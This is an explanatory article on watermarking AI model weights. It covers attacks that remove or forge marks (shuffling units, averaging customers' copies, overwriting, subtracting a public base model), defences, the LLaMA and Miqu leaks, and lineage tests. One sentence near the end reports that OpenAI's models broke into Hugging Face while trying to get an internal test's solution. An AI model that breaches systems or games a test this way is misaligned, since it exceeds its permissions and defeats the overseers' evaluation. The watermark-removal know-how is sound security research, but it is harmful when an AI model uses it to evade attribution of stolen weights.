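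De Sousa Trias and colleagues tested cosine matching on nine networks for tasks such as classifying pictures and compressing video. They shuffled one layer in each network, altered the network in some other way, and counted how many units they could return to their original positions. After further training for up to 10% of the original training time, they recovered all the units in every network. After rounding the weights to four bits, they recovered at least 98% in eight of the nine, although most of those networks no longer worked.

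Heavy pruning made the shuffled units harder to put back in order. With 99% of the shuffled layer's weights removed, the researchers recovered only 79% of the units in ResNet-101, though the network's error rose only from 22.6% to 26.0%. The worst result was for YOLO-v5n, a small object-detection network, where removing 91% of the layer's weights barely affected accuracy but left a third of the units in the wrong places. These networks have connections that bypass the pruned layer, so they can work without most of it. The researchers report that when they pruned the whole network instead, the results resembled those for the other networks.

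A spread code can be detected even if some units are misplaced. If the owner misplaces 21% of the units at random, a blind correlator retains 79% of its reading, so a z-score of 84 falls to 66. An informed detector should leave out any unit without a clear match, because subtracting the wrong original weights adds far more interference than the unit's mark contributes in signal.

The cosine also ignores scale, so rescaling can't prevent a match. De Sousa Trias and colleagues treat this as a danger when checking a model for tampering. They rescaled weights in a street-scene network without compensating elsewhere, and it stopped detecting a pedestrian while every cosine remained 1. To catch such changes, they also compare the lengths of the weight lists. For a watermark, the owner can use the lengths to work out how much to rescale each unit, and a cosine near −1 to identify a reversed sign.

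### Restoring the order without the original

Without the original, the owner needs another way to tell the units apart. Sorting them by the size of their weights can fail when the weights are rounded. De Sousa Trias and colleagues found neighbouring sizes only about 0.00001 apart in one layer, so rounding scrambled the order before it hurt accuracy.

Another way to identify units is by how they respond to special inputs. *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021) generates such inputs and uses error-correcting codes to tolerate some confusion between units. The method worked against reordering in the paper's experiments, but De Sousa Trias and colleagues object that it never recovers every unit and that the tests covered only the first layers of a network. They tried a simpler version, which could locate only 10% of the units after 1%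 more training. Learning a separate input for each unit was reliable, but the inputs took up more space than the model.

Reordering therefore makes blind detection much less convenient. A blind detector normally needs only the code and the suspect file, but if someone has shuffled the units, the owner also needs the original model.

### Matching and false alarms

Trying thousands of possible matches for every unit doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, provided the owner matches against the unmarked original. Neither the original nor an innocent model depends on the code, so the restored order doesn't either. The owner applies the code only after restoring the order, so the lemma gives the same rate as for an unshuffled file. The owner can also use the same restored order to test all 1,000 customers' codes.

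Matching against the marked copy, as TATTOOED does, is less safe. For each marked unit, the owner picks the suspect unit that resembles it most, which favors units that happen to resemble the nudges. In a model with 32 layers of 11,008 hidden units and nudges a thousandth the size of the weights, this would raise an unrelated model's z-score from 0 to about 2 on average. That is still below a threshold of 6.5, but the calculated false-alarm rate would be too low. The bias grows with the strength of the mark, so it could be serious if TATTOOED's mark was as large as the weights.

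### Heavy fine-tuning, added units and merging

The published experiments don't cover long further training, the hardest realistic test of matching, but Altaf's measurements give some idea of what would happen. The models trained for much longer on code or mathematics had cosines of 0.20 to 0.60 with their starting weights. Even 0.20 is more than three times the 0.06 that the best wrong match would reach, which suggests that an owner could still restore the order after the mark had become weak.

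However, those cosines are for whole models, and some units must have changed more than others. Trained units may also resemble each other more than random ones do. TATTOOED tested retraining and shuffling separately, so its results don't settle the question.

Added units should cause little trouble for an owner who has the original weights. Units with random weights would match nothing in the original, so the owner could ignore them. Copies of a unit would all match the same original unit, so the owner could keep one set of incoming weights and sum the outgoing weights. The owner would have to work forward from the input, because units added to one layer give the next layer extra inputs. Yan and colleagues thought this recovery was possible but didn't measure it.

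Merging is unlikely to hide the original order of the units. Averaging two models produces a working one only if their units already correspond, so the thief has to merge before shuffling. An equal merge of two models fine-tuned from the same parent would still closely resemble that parent. Merging would weaken the mark, as it did in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, but the owner could still find it.

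Someone may also use the stolen layers to build a model of a different shape. *FNF* (2026) cites SOLAR-10.7B, a larger model that reuses weights from Mistral-7B. An owner would then have to match whole layers before matching units, which should add little work because a model has only a few dozen layers. FNF is a fingerprint that compares how two models' internal activity responds to text. It still recognised related models after its designers had reordered and rescaled four language models, so an owner could use it to choose which suspect models to try matching.

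### Marks that don't depend on order

Owners could avoid the problem by marking something that reordering doesn't change. A plain correlator, which multiplies each weight by its chip and adds the results, can't do this by itself. If a thief can reorder both the rows and the columns of a matrix, the sum stays the same under every reordering only if all the chips are equal, which leaves no secret code.

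Products of matrices are more promising. An attention head multiplies a token's list of numbers by one matrix to get a query and by another to get a key. The dot product of one token's query and another's key is a score. Reordering the channels doesn't change that score, and neither does multiplying the query and key matrices by a matrix and its inverse. Each score also belongs to a particular pair of tokens, such as "big" and "house", so the owner knows where to find it.

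Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) build a watermark on these products in *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*. They calculate a matrix of the products from a secret set of common tokens. They then adjust 5 to 20 values at each of 50 other places in the table of token lists, so that multiplying by the matrix, after a secret rearrangement, gives a result close to zero. To test a suspect model, they compare the result at each place with the results from random keys. If enough of the 50 places rank near the top, they conclude that the mark is present.

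Detection succeeded in every unmodified copy of three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Llama3-8B's average score on ten benchmarks was 65.6 before marking and between 65.6 and 66.1 afterwards. Detection stayed close to 100% with 10% of the weights pruned, and accuracy dropped sharply when more than 30% were pruned. Rounding the weights to four bits did no harm except in the multi-user version of the smallest model, where detection fell to 84%.

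After five rounds of fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples, most of the marked places still ranked in the top 20%. Guo and colleagues calculate that if each place has an 80% chance of staying there, a test that requires 30 of the 50 to do so would detect the mark 99.96% of the time. Among 100,000 users, the chance of matching the wrong user would be 0.007%. Both figures assume that the 50 places succeed or fail independently, which fine-tuning doesn't guarantee. The scheme also counts only 50 places, so it has little of the processing gain that comes from adding up millions of weights.

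The scheme still needs the original model. The secret rearrangements depend on the order of the channels, so the detector first restores that order by cosine matching, which Guo and colleagues call reliable, citing *Find the Lady*. The products protect the mark against changes inside the attention heads, but the detector still has to match shuffled channels. A rotation would need a further step, because no single rotated channel corresponds to an original one. Guo and colleagues tested robustness to pruning, rounding, fine-tuning and collusion, but not to reordering.

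A message can also be hidden in the order of the units. The order of 4,096 units can encode about 43,000 bits without affecting the output, but anyone can erase the message by shuffling the units again. Guo and colleagues make a similar objection to the watermark of Fernandez and others, which uses the symmetries of transformers.

### New weights with nothing to find

Matching works because a shuffled model still contains the owner's weights. A distilled model does not contain them if the thief started it from random weights, and it often has a different number of layers and units.

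The signal term in the correlator's sum is then zero, and summing over more weights doesn't increase it. Any trace of the code would have to pass through the stolen model's outputs and then line up with the same positions in a network that started from different weights. The new network also has no host weights to match, so there is no original order to restore. The owner's z-score would average zero, as it would for an honestly trained model.

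Reordering takes a few matrix operations, whereas distillation takes a training run. Yan and colleagues say most distillation methods also need suitable data. They describe distillation as a more resource-intensive alternative but don't test it. A thief who has the weights can generate training text cheaply. At the rate RAND cited in 2024, 100 billion tokens would cost up to $500,000, not including the training itself.

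A thief may try to save money by starting the new network from the stolen weights, perhaps after removing some layers. This affects the correlator in the same way as long fine-tuning, and both the host weights and the mark may survive. If the thief starts from random weights instead, the owner might still find evidence in the text the new model generates, as Zhao and colleagues' imitation test suggests. Failing to detect the mark in the weights therefore doesn't prove that a model was made without using the stolen one.

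## Attacks that learn something about the code

A thief who shuffles a network's units defeats a correlator without learning anything about the code. But a marked copy can contain traces of the code, and a thief who also has the unmarked weights or other customers' copies can find many more.

### A wider spread of weights

Adding a mark makes weights slightly more varied. If the host weights have RMS size W and the mark has RMS size a, the marked weights have RMS size √(W² + a²). Wang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, used this effect against the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, which trains a network until its correlator totals have the right signs. The standard deviation of the marked layer grew with the length of the message, so they could detect the mark and work out the message's length before overwriting the mark.

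Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González derive this growth for plain gradient descent with orthogonal codes. Each bit adds its own code to the weights, so the added variance is proportional to the number of bits. In their test, though, the variance of a layer's 82,944 weights was about 0.0012 before marking and 0.00119 after a 256-bit message was embedded, so a thief would have learned very little from it.

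The risk depends on the mark's strength. For normally distributed weights, the mark raises the variance by a fraction a²/W², while chance variation is about √(2/N). In the 7-billion-weight example, the rise is one part in a million and the chance variation is 17 parts in a million, so even a thief who knew the expected variance of the unmarked weights couldn't detect the mark from the variance. If a mark is as large as its host, as Uchida and colleagues' figures suggest for their layer of 576 averaged weights, the variance doubles, while chance variation is only 6%.

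### Why Adam leaves two spikes

A mark can also change the shape of the weight distribution, as it did when training with Adam split a layer's weights into two spikes. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González trace the spikes to the sum of the codes. If every message bit is a 1, the embedding penalty at first pulls each weight in proportion to the sum of its 256 code values.

If three weights have sums of +2, +15 and −20, plain gradient descent moves them in those proportions. The sums follow a bell curve, so the layer's histogram keeps its single peak. Adam mostly uses only the sign of each gradient, so all three weights move at nearly the same speed. With a learning rate of one millionth, 32,140 steps can move a weight by about 0.03, which is farther than most of the original weights were from zero.

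The spikes show that a mark is present and also give the probable sign of each weight's sum, positive in the right-hand spike and negative in the left-hand one. A thief could push both spikes back towards zero and undo much of the embedding without knowing any individual code, although Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González didn't test this. When they weakened the penalty, the layer's histogram kept its shape better, but the changes to the weights still formed two spikes, which a thief who had the original weights would see.

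Their remedy, called block-orthonormal projections, is to multiply the weights and gradients by a secret rotation before each Adam step and reverse the rotation afterwards. Adam still moves all the rotated values by similar amounts, but each real weight is a mixture of thousands of them, so the changes to the real weights follow a bell curve again. Rotating the whole layer would take a matrix of almost seven billion entries, so they divide the layer into 12 blocks of 6,912 weights and use the same smaller matrix for each.

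To compare how the two versions respond to pruning, they trained both until the messages were about equally durable. Removing 35% of the marked layer's weights caused no bit errors in either version, but it lowered picture quality by about 1 dB in the rotated version and more than 3 dB in the ordinary Adam version. With 82% removed, both had a bit error rate of 2%, and quality had fallen from about 32 dB to 25 dB with the rotation and just under 24 dB without it.

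The rotation made the network more tolerant of pruning, which helps a thief who knows which layer holds the mark. The owner benefits if the thief doesn't know, because pruning 82% of every layer to be sure of hitting the right one reduced quality to less than 18 dB.

### Writing a second mark over the first

A second mark with an independent code acts like any other unrelated noise, so it barely disturbs a mark that the owner added directly. In the 7-billion-weight example, a thief would have to add almost 200 million marks of the same strength to lower the blind z-score from 84 to 6.

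Training in a second message has a different effect. It doesn't add a fixed pattern but adjusts the weights until the new correlator totals reach their targets, whatever the totals were before. Suppose a layer has M averaged weights, both messages have T bits, and all the totals end up the same size, p. The new targets fix the weights in T of the M available directions. Anything the old mark contributed in those directions disappears, which shrinks the old totals to (1 − T/M)·p on average. The new message also adds interference to each old total, with a typical size of p·√(T/(M − T)). Leaving out smaller terms, each old bit has a z-score of

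z = (1 − T/M) · √(M/T − 1)

This agrees quite well with the overwriting test that Uchida and colleagues ran with 256-bit messages.

| Averaged weights | Share of directions fixed | Predicted errors in old message | Measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 44% | 27% | 30.9% |
| 1,152 | 22% | 7% | 8.6% |
| 2,304 | 11% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

It also explains why extra weights helped more than the √N rule predicted. A larger layer both lowers the interference and preserves more of the old mark.

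In *RIGA*, Wang and Kerschbaum (2021) offer another explanation, that a random new key is likely to resemble the old one at some bit positions. But two random codes of 576 numbers typically overlap by only about 4%, so a close match between individual codes should be rare. The 256 new codes together weaken the old mark because they cover 44% of the space. The attack they describe embeds a new message with a new key in every epoch. If each epoch removes 44% of what is left of the old mark, only 5% remains after five epochs.

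In a 7-billion-weight model, a trained 64-bit message would fix only about one in 109 million directions, so overwriting is mainly a danger to crowded layers. A thief could train in a far longer message, but would have to replace much of the model to fix a large share of the directions. Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, still list overwriting as a weakness of weight-based marks.

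### Training a network to hide the mark

RIGA is designed to prevent both detection and overwriting. While the owner trains the marked network, a second network learns to distinguish the marked network's weights from those of unmarked networks, and the marked network learns to produce weights that the second network misclassifies. A third network replaces the correlator and reads the message from the weights.

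Wang and Kerschbaum tested the hiding against an attacker's classifier trained on 1,024 marked and 1,024 unmarked networks. Without hiding, the classifier recognised marks from RIGA and two older schemes more than 90% of the time. With hiding, its accuracy rarely exceeded 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In another test, an attacker who knew the training data and the marked layer embedded new messages of up to 512 bits. RIGA's original 256-bit message had no errors afterwards in any of the three networks, which recognised digits, classified faces and rated reviews. The same attack removed the watermark of Uchida and colleagues.

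The protection takes a lot of computation because the owner first has to train unmarked networks for comparison. Wang and Kerschbaum trained 500 for each task, which would be infeasible for a large language model. The owner also can no longer calculate the false-alarm rate, because the key is now a network trained on the marked weights instead of a code drawn at random. Wang and Kerschbaum could only test for false matches, which they did by hiding the same logo in two separately trained networks. One owner's reader recovered only a blur from the other's network.

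### Subtracting a public base model

When a company fine-tunes a public model and then watermarks it, anyone can download the weights it started from. A thief who subtracts those weights from the marked model's is left with only the fine-tuning change and the watermark. The theorem of Christ and colleagues gives little assurance here, because it assumes that the thief is unsure of the original values.

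The mark's safety then depends on how well the fine-tuning change hides it. In Altaf's measurements, supervised fine-tuning moved OLMo 2's weights by 9.8% of their size, about 100 times the nudge in the 7-billion-weight example. If that change looks like Gaussian noise, subtracting the best estimate of the mark removes only about one part in 10,000 of the mark.

Reinforcement learning moved the same model's weights by only 0.3%, and Zhu and colleagues found that it can leave most stored weights unchanged. A weight that training left unchanged differs from the base model only by the watermark's nudge. If 70% of the weights are unchanged and the file is precise enough to show the nudges, a thief can look for differences of exactly that size and reset those weights to their base values. The blind z-score would drop from 84 to about 25, and the model would work as well as before.

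A merged LoRA update hides the mark even less. The thief can use the same decomposition that lets an informed owner strip out a rank-16 update, but keep the 16 directions and discard everything else, including more than 99% of the mark in the earlier example. The owner could put the mark within those 16 directions instead, but they offer less than 1% as many adjustable numbers, so the processing gain would be much smaller.

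### Averaging several customers' copies

Customers with differently marked copies of one model can average them. Suppose K customers each have the host weights plus a mark of strength a, made with their own independent code. The average is

wᵢ + (a/K)·(c₁ᵢ + c₂ᵢ + … + c_Kᵢ)

where c₁ᵢ is the first customer's chip for weight i. Correlating this with the first customer's code gives N·a/K from that customer's mark. The host still contributes W√N, and the other marks are negligible beside it, so

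z (blind) ≈ √N · a/(K·W)

Averaging K copies therefore divides the blind z-score by K.

An informed owner subtracts the host weights, which leaves only the K marks. Independent codes add as squares, so the RMS size of what remains is a/√K. If nobody has changed the weights in any other way,

z (informed) = N·(a/K) / (√N · a/√K) = √(N/K)

The informed z-score falls only by a factor of √K. In the 7-billion-weight example, with a separate code for each customer and a threshold of 6.5, a blind detector can typically identify the members of a group of 12, but for a group of 13 its z-score drops to 6.4. An informed detector would have a z-score of about 26,000 for a group of ten. If the group also fine-tunes the average enough to move the weights by 10%, the fine-tuning becomes the main interference, and the informed z-score falls to about 840/K. The owner could then identify the members of groups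 of up to about 129.

*Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2023) derives the same square-root law for a trained mark. They project 73,728 weights of a digit-recognising network onto 1,000 secret directions, one for each possible customer, and train each copy to point in its customer's direction. A leaker's reading is 1 if they acted alone and averages 1/√K if K customers colluded. With six colluders it is about 0.41, while an innocent customer's random reading would be around 0.03. They conclude that the owner could identify all six, even after fine-tuning or pruning 80% of the weights.

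Colluders can do better by adding noise about as large as a single mark, which would hardly affect the model. This noise doesn't shrink with the number of copies, so the informed z-score becomes roughly √N/K. In the 7-billion-weight example, a group of about 12,900 could escape. Funda Ergun, Joe Kilian and Ravi Kumar proved in 1999 that a similar limit applies to every watermark in their theoretical model. On the order of √(n/ln n) copies are enough to defeat any scheme on a document with an effective length of n. For n = 7 billion, the formula gives about 17,600, up to a constant factor that the bound doesn't specify.

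### Taking the midpoint instead

If every chip is +1 or −1 and every nudge is the same size, a much smaller group can escape. Suppose a host weight is 0.02000 and each nudge is 0.00002. Every copy contains either 0.02002 or 0.01998, so colluders who see both values can take the midpoint and recover the host weight exactly. The mark survives only in weights where all K copies agree, which make up 1/2^(K−1) of the marked weights.

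| Copies combined | Blind z-score after averaging | Blind z-score after taking midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 42 |
| 3 | 28 | 21 |
| 4 | 21 | 10 |
| 5 | 17 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 0.2 |

Five colluders could escape a blind detector, compared with the 13 needed when they only averaged. If they also added noise as large as the mark, 15 could escape an informed detector.

The owner can prevent this by drawing the nudges from a bell curve, as Cox and colleagues did for images in 1997. The copies then contain many different values instead of two, and the midpoint of the highest and lowest is no longer the host weight. For a bell curve, the gaps between copies contain no information about how far the copies' average is from the host weight. Taking midpoints therefore leaves each colluder's average reading at 1/K, the same as averaging the copies does.

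### Messages that survive a group

Averaging is more damaging if each customer's mark is a message and the owner rounds every total to a 0 or 1. Two random messages disagree on about half their bits. The totals for those bits cancel, so the owner reads them at random, and each colluder's message matches about 75% of the bits the owner reads. In larger groups, the owner reads each bit as the value that most of the colluders' messages have.

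In *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured this for four ways of marking an image generator with a 48-bit message. They read the marks from the generated images rather than the weights, but a simple majority vote predicts the results closely.

| Copies averaged | Match predicted by majority vote | Match measured |
|---|---|---|
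| 2 | 75% | 75–77% |
| 3 | 75% | 72–77% |
| 5 | 69% | 67–71% |
| 10 | 64% | 61–64% |
| 20 | 59% | 56–59% |

An owner who reads the weights can avoid much of this loss by keeping the totals. With two colluders and a 64-bit message, about 32 totals will be near zero because the colluders' messages disagree there. The other 32 will be strong and match both messages. An innocent customer's message has about a one in four billion chance of matching all 32.

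Chen, Rouhani and colleagues designed messages around this behaviour in *DeepMarks* (2019). They train each customer's message into the weights and count a bit as 1 only if the reading from the averaged model is above 0.85, so a bit stays 1 only if every colluder has a 1 there. In their seven-customer example, customer 6 has 1100110 and customer 7 has 1110001, so averaging their models gives 1100000, a result that no other group of customers produces.

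A 31-bit version serves 31 customers and can identify any group of up to five. For a tolerance of five, the number of customers is v(v − 1)/30, where v is the number of bits, so 1,000 customers would need about 174 bits. In a test with three colluders, Chen and colleagues identified the group every time, compared with 3.84% of the time for ordinary messages in Uchida and colleagues' scheme. That comparison overstates DeepMarks' advantage, because for the ordinary messages Chen and colleagues picked at random among all the groups that fitted the reading. Overwriting was a greater problem, because a new message in the same layer corrupted 6% of the bits in one network and 1% in another, which can be enough to prevent an exact match.

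Gábor Tardos's codes work even if the owner doesn't know how the colluders will combine their copies. The owner picks a secret random probability for each bit position, then sets each customer's bit to 1 with that probability. If only 10% of customers have a 1 at some position and the leaked model has a 1 there, each customer with a 1 gains three points and everyone else loses a third of a point. The average change for innocent customers is zero, because 0.1 × 3 equals 0.9 × ⅓. Over many positions, their scores vary randomly around zero, while colluders' scores tend to rise. The codes are guaranteed to work only if the colluders can't change a bit that is the same in all their copies.

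Resisting collusion requires a long code. *Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (2022) summarizes Tardos's construction and gives its length as 100c² times the logarithm of one over the false-accusation rate, where c is the number of colluders. Five colluders and a rate of one in a billion require 52,500 bits. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, show that a code about a fifth as long is typically enough. But even 10,500 bits would leave only 667,000 weights per bit in the 7-billion-weight example, and a blind detector would misread about a fifth of the bits before any attack.

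Tardos codes are more attractive when the owner can only query a suspect service. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González used them to choose each copy's answers to secret test inputs. Finding a single leaker among 100 customers took 18 queries on average, compared with 600 if each customer had separate test inputs. They also identified at least one member of every six-customer group they simulated. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models, giving each of 2,048 copies a different set of secret queries and answers. It reports nearly perfect detection of three-way collusion once the owner has more than 2,048 queries to distribute.

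### Copies that break when averaged

Fei and colleagues instead try to make the averaged model useless. They add a small marked module to an image generator, then reorder, rescale and reverse the signs of its parameters differently for each customer. Like a thief's shuffling, these changes leave each copy working as before, but averaging two copies combines parameters that don't correspond. Averaging raised FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real pictures (lower is better), from about 24 to 80. Even giving another copy a weight of just 10% in the average caused severe damage. *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios* (2025) also reports a sharp loss of image quality after averaging, in a scheme whose copies are designed for different watermark signals.

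Fei and colleagues also tried picking each parameter at random from one of two copies, and tried keeping whichever copy's parameter was larger in magnitude. Both attacks ruined the pictures. But colluders could first put the two copies' parameters in the same order, which none of these attacks does. In a large language model, colluders could match the units of two copies by cosine similarity as easily as the owner can. The module that Fei and colleagues add has only about four parameters per channel, which makes this matching less reliable. Colluders who understood the module could probably work out what it does to each channel in each copy and average those effects instead.

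## Real leaks and what a detected mark proves

Colluding customers have to find each other first. In the two best-known leaks of language-model weights, one recipient acting alone was apparently enough.

### A download link in the torrent

Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA language model case by case. On 3 March 2023, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a torrent of the model on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta didn't deny the leak and conceded that some people had tried to get around its approval process. It also filed takedown requests.

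A developer who posts as shawwn found a working download link that the leaker had left among the torrent's files. Meta had apparently issued the link to one approved recipient. The developer guessed that Meta would identify that person by checking the link against its records, but Meta didn't say in its statement whether it had.

Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reported that the leaker had left a "unique identifier code" in the model. This was probably the same link rather than a watermark, and anyone could have removed it by deleting one file. If Meta sent every recipient the same weights, nothing else in the torrent could be traced to a particular recipient.

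### The copy that Mistral called watermarked

Around 28 January 2024, the user Miqu Dev posted a 70-billion-parameter model, miqu-1-70b, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that it was an old Mistral model, retrained from Meta's Llama 2. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer for leaking a "quantised (and watermarked)" version. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, Mensch didn't ask for the files to be removed and only joked that the poster might consider attribution.

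The first half of that description fits the files on miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* page, which were rounded to roughly two and four bits per weight. The watermark is harder to check because Mensch didn't describe the method, and Mistral doesn't appear to have explained it since. "Watermark" could mean a pattern in the weights or secret inputs that trigger an odd response. Mensch also didn't say how Mistral had identified the customer. Mistral may have used the watermark, but it could also have relied on download records, a confession, or the fact that few customers had that version.

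If Mistral had added a spread code to the weights before rounding them, the code should have survived. Two bits allow only four levels, but if the weights follow a bell curve and the levels are evenly spaced and well chosen, a blind detector would keep about 94% of its z-score.

Other users soon changed the model further. One converted it back to an ordinary format, which can't have restored the precision lost to rounding. Another, wolfram, lists that converted copy in *miqu-1-103b-GGUF* as the base of a 103-billion-parameter model. An owner would have to match that model's layers to the original's before looking for a code in it, as with SOLAR-10.7B.

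No owner seems to have publicly confirmed a comparable leak from 2025 or 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they were trying to get the solution to an internal test.

Two leaks provide very little evidence about watermarks. Neither leaker is known to have tried to remove a mark, and neither company published a detector's results. Both leaks became known because the leaker posted the files openly. A thief who ran a stolen model in private might never be noticed, so nobody can estimate from these cases how often weights leak or how often a mark identifies the source.

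### Showing descent without a mark

Outsiders could check one part of Mensch's account without knowing anything about the watermark. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compared miqu's weights with those of Llama 2 70B. If the two models had started from independent random weights, a match this close would have had a probability below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of the number format they used. For two other models of the same shape, the probabilities were 0.57 and 0.54, as expected for unrelated models.

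The test uses the order of the hidden units. Ordinary training treats unit 5 no differently from unit 900, so a unit's place in the list depends only on the random starting weights. The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other, by cosine similarity. If the models are unrelated, the counterparts come out in random order. If one model descends from the other, unit 5 pairs with unit 5 and unit 900 with unit 900. A rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree, and the test combines the results from all the layers.

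The test gives an exact p-value, which is the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this well. The proof assumes that one of the two models was trained in the ordinary way and assumes nothing about the other, so an owner can rely on the test without trusting whoever supplied the suspect file.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the architecture of Llama 7B, which make 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values so small that they reached the limit of the number format. One of the related models, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. By that measure, Llama 2 was closer to the unrelated first LLaMA than to its own descendant CodeLlama.

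A thief can defeat the exact test by shuffling the units, which also defeats a plain correlator. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test. Each hidden unit in these models has two lists of incoming weights, and the model multiplies their results together, so a thief who moves one list has to move the other with it. The test pairs the units of one model with those of the other twice, once using each list's response to sample text, and checks whether the two pairings agree. They agree in related models, however the thief has shuffled the units.

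This version also found all 69 related pairs. It still linked a fine-tuned model to Llama 2 after the researchers replaced any one of the fine-tuned model's 32 blocks of hidden units with a block twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the old one.

The second test's p-values have not been proven valid. On the 141 unrelated pairs they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, so about one pair in a hundred would fall below 0.01. That is good evidence about moderate thresholds, but 141 pairs drawn from 21 models are too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of one in a billion. In a stricter check, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random weights. The test gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 at four stages of training. The 0.03 could be chance, since at least one of four p-values would be that low about 10% of the time.

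Other recent tests also do well. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports that every weight-based method it compared ranked all related pairs above all unrelated ones when nobody had tampered with the models. The paper's own score, which is near 1 for a descendant, averaged 0.999 for copies of GPT-2 rounded to eight or six bits and 0.98 after one round of fine-tuning. The lowest score after pruning 30% to 70% of the weights was 0.855. These figures come from only 21 altered copies of three models.

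*modelDNA* (2026) counts at least ten papers since 2024 whose lineage signals survive fine-tuning, merging, pruning or rounding. It treats a false accusation as the worst possible error, so its tool gives no verdict on borderline scores. The tool needs only 100 to 300 megabytes of samples from a 7-billion-parameter model.

A shared ancestor can complicate such a comparison. Miqu resembles Llama 2, but so does every other model trained from Llama 2. If Mistral had wanted to show that miqu came from its own model, it would have had to look for similarities that the common base doesn't explain. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to distinguish models that share a base from models that merely belong to the same series and from models with independent origins.

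### What only a mark can show

An owner who has the original weights can usually show without a watermark that another model descends from them. Informed detection also needs the original weights, so a faint mark adds little in a simple ownership dispute. A blind mark could still be convenient, because the owner could show descent without handing the original weights to a court or an opposing expert.

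The mark is needed to tell apart copies of the same model, which no lineage test can do. Both real leaks raised this problem, because Meta and Mistral each knew the leaked model was theirs but needed to find out which recipient had passed it on.

Even a perfectly read mark identifies only the leaked copy, not the person who leaked it. An employee of a customer leaked Miqu, but an intruder could have taken the same file from the customer's server. The leak could also come from the owner's company, where someone may have kept the marked copies before sending them out. An owner who holds every customer's code could add one customer's mark to a fresh copy and leak it. A customer accused because of a mark could reasonably ask who had access to the codes and whether anyone outside the owner's company had recorded which customer received each copy.

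### Making a key to fit the weights

Anyone who has a model can also find a "watermark" in it that nobody put there. The false-alarm calculations apply only if the owner drew the code before looking at the suspect weights, but a forger can look at the weights first and then choose a code that matches them.

Suppose four unmarked weights are 0.03, −0.01, 0.02 and −0.04. The forger picks the code + − + −, so each chip has the same sign as its weight. All the products are then positive, and the correlator outputs 0.10, which clearly reads as a 1. To get a 0, the forger flips every sign in the code. This works for every bit of any message, because the forger chooses a whole code for each bit and only needs the correlator's output to have the right sign.

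In the 7-billion-weight example, a code copied from the signs of the weights would give a z-score of about 67,000, compared with 84 for the genuine mark. A score that high would look suspicious, but the forger can instead draw a random code and flip only about one chip in 1,600 to match the sign of its weight, which gives a z-score of 84 and leaves the code looking random.

Informed detection doesn't prevent this, because the forger can invent an original too. The forger draws any code, subtracts its nudges from the leaked file and presents the result as the unmarked original. When the forger compares the leaked file with this fake original, the forger's mark shows up perfectly. The same comparison makes the mark appear in the real owner's original too. The owner can find the genuine mark in the fake original in the same way, so the two claims look alike.

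Yao and colleagues used a more general method to forge marks for published schemes. They froze the weights, picked a random message and trained the key until the detector extracted that message. The table shows how much of the forged message the detectors recovered from ResNet-18, an image classifier. VoteMark is a later scheme that takes a majority vote over several noisy readings, and NeuralMark is Yao and colleagues' own scheme.

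| Scheme | How they forged the mark | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | Trained a key to fit | 100% | 100% |
| VoteMark | Trained a key to fit | 100% | 100% |
| Greedy Residuals | Tried ten random messages | 50.7% | 52.9% |
| NeuralMark | Tried ten random messages | 48.6% | 49.4% |

The comparison is uneven because Greedy Residuals has no secret key to train, and Yao and colleagues considered training one for NeuralMark infeasible, so they only checked that random guesses fail. The case for NeuralMark therefore depends on its design rather than these percentages.

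### Fixing the key in advance

The simplest defence is for the owner to prove that they chose the code before anyone else had the weights. The owner can run the code through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string that nobody can feasibly reproduce from a different file. The owner deposits the string with a notary or publishes it in a dated record, then releases the model. In a dispute, the owner reveals the code and anyone can check that it matches the string. A forger who fits a code to the weights later has no record dated before the release.

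The deposit should also cover the choice of marked weights, the detection threshold and the original model, or the owner could adjust those afterwards. The owner has to make it before the first customer receives a copy, because that customer could otherwise fit a key and deposit it first. Anyone who learns a revealed code can subtract its mark, so the code can't be relied on again. If each customer has a separate code, the owner has to reveal only one.

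An owner can also give up the freedom to choose the chips. If everyone agrees to generate the code from a short seed with a standard hash function, a forger can only try one seed after another. At a threshold of 6.5, about one seed in 25 billion would pass by chance. Testing that many on 7 billion weights would take about three weeks at 100 trillion operations a second, which is feasible for a determined forger. At a threshold of 13.4, the chance per seed is below one in 2¹²⁸, which makes the search infeasible. The genuine mark in the example, at 84, would still pass.

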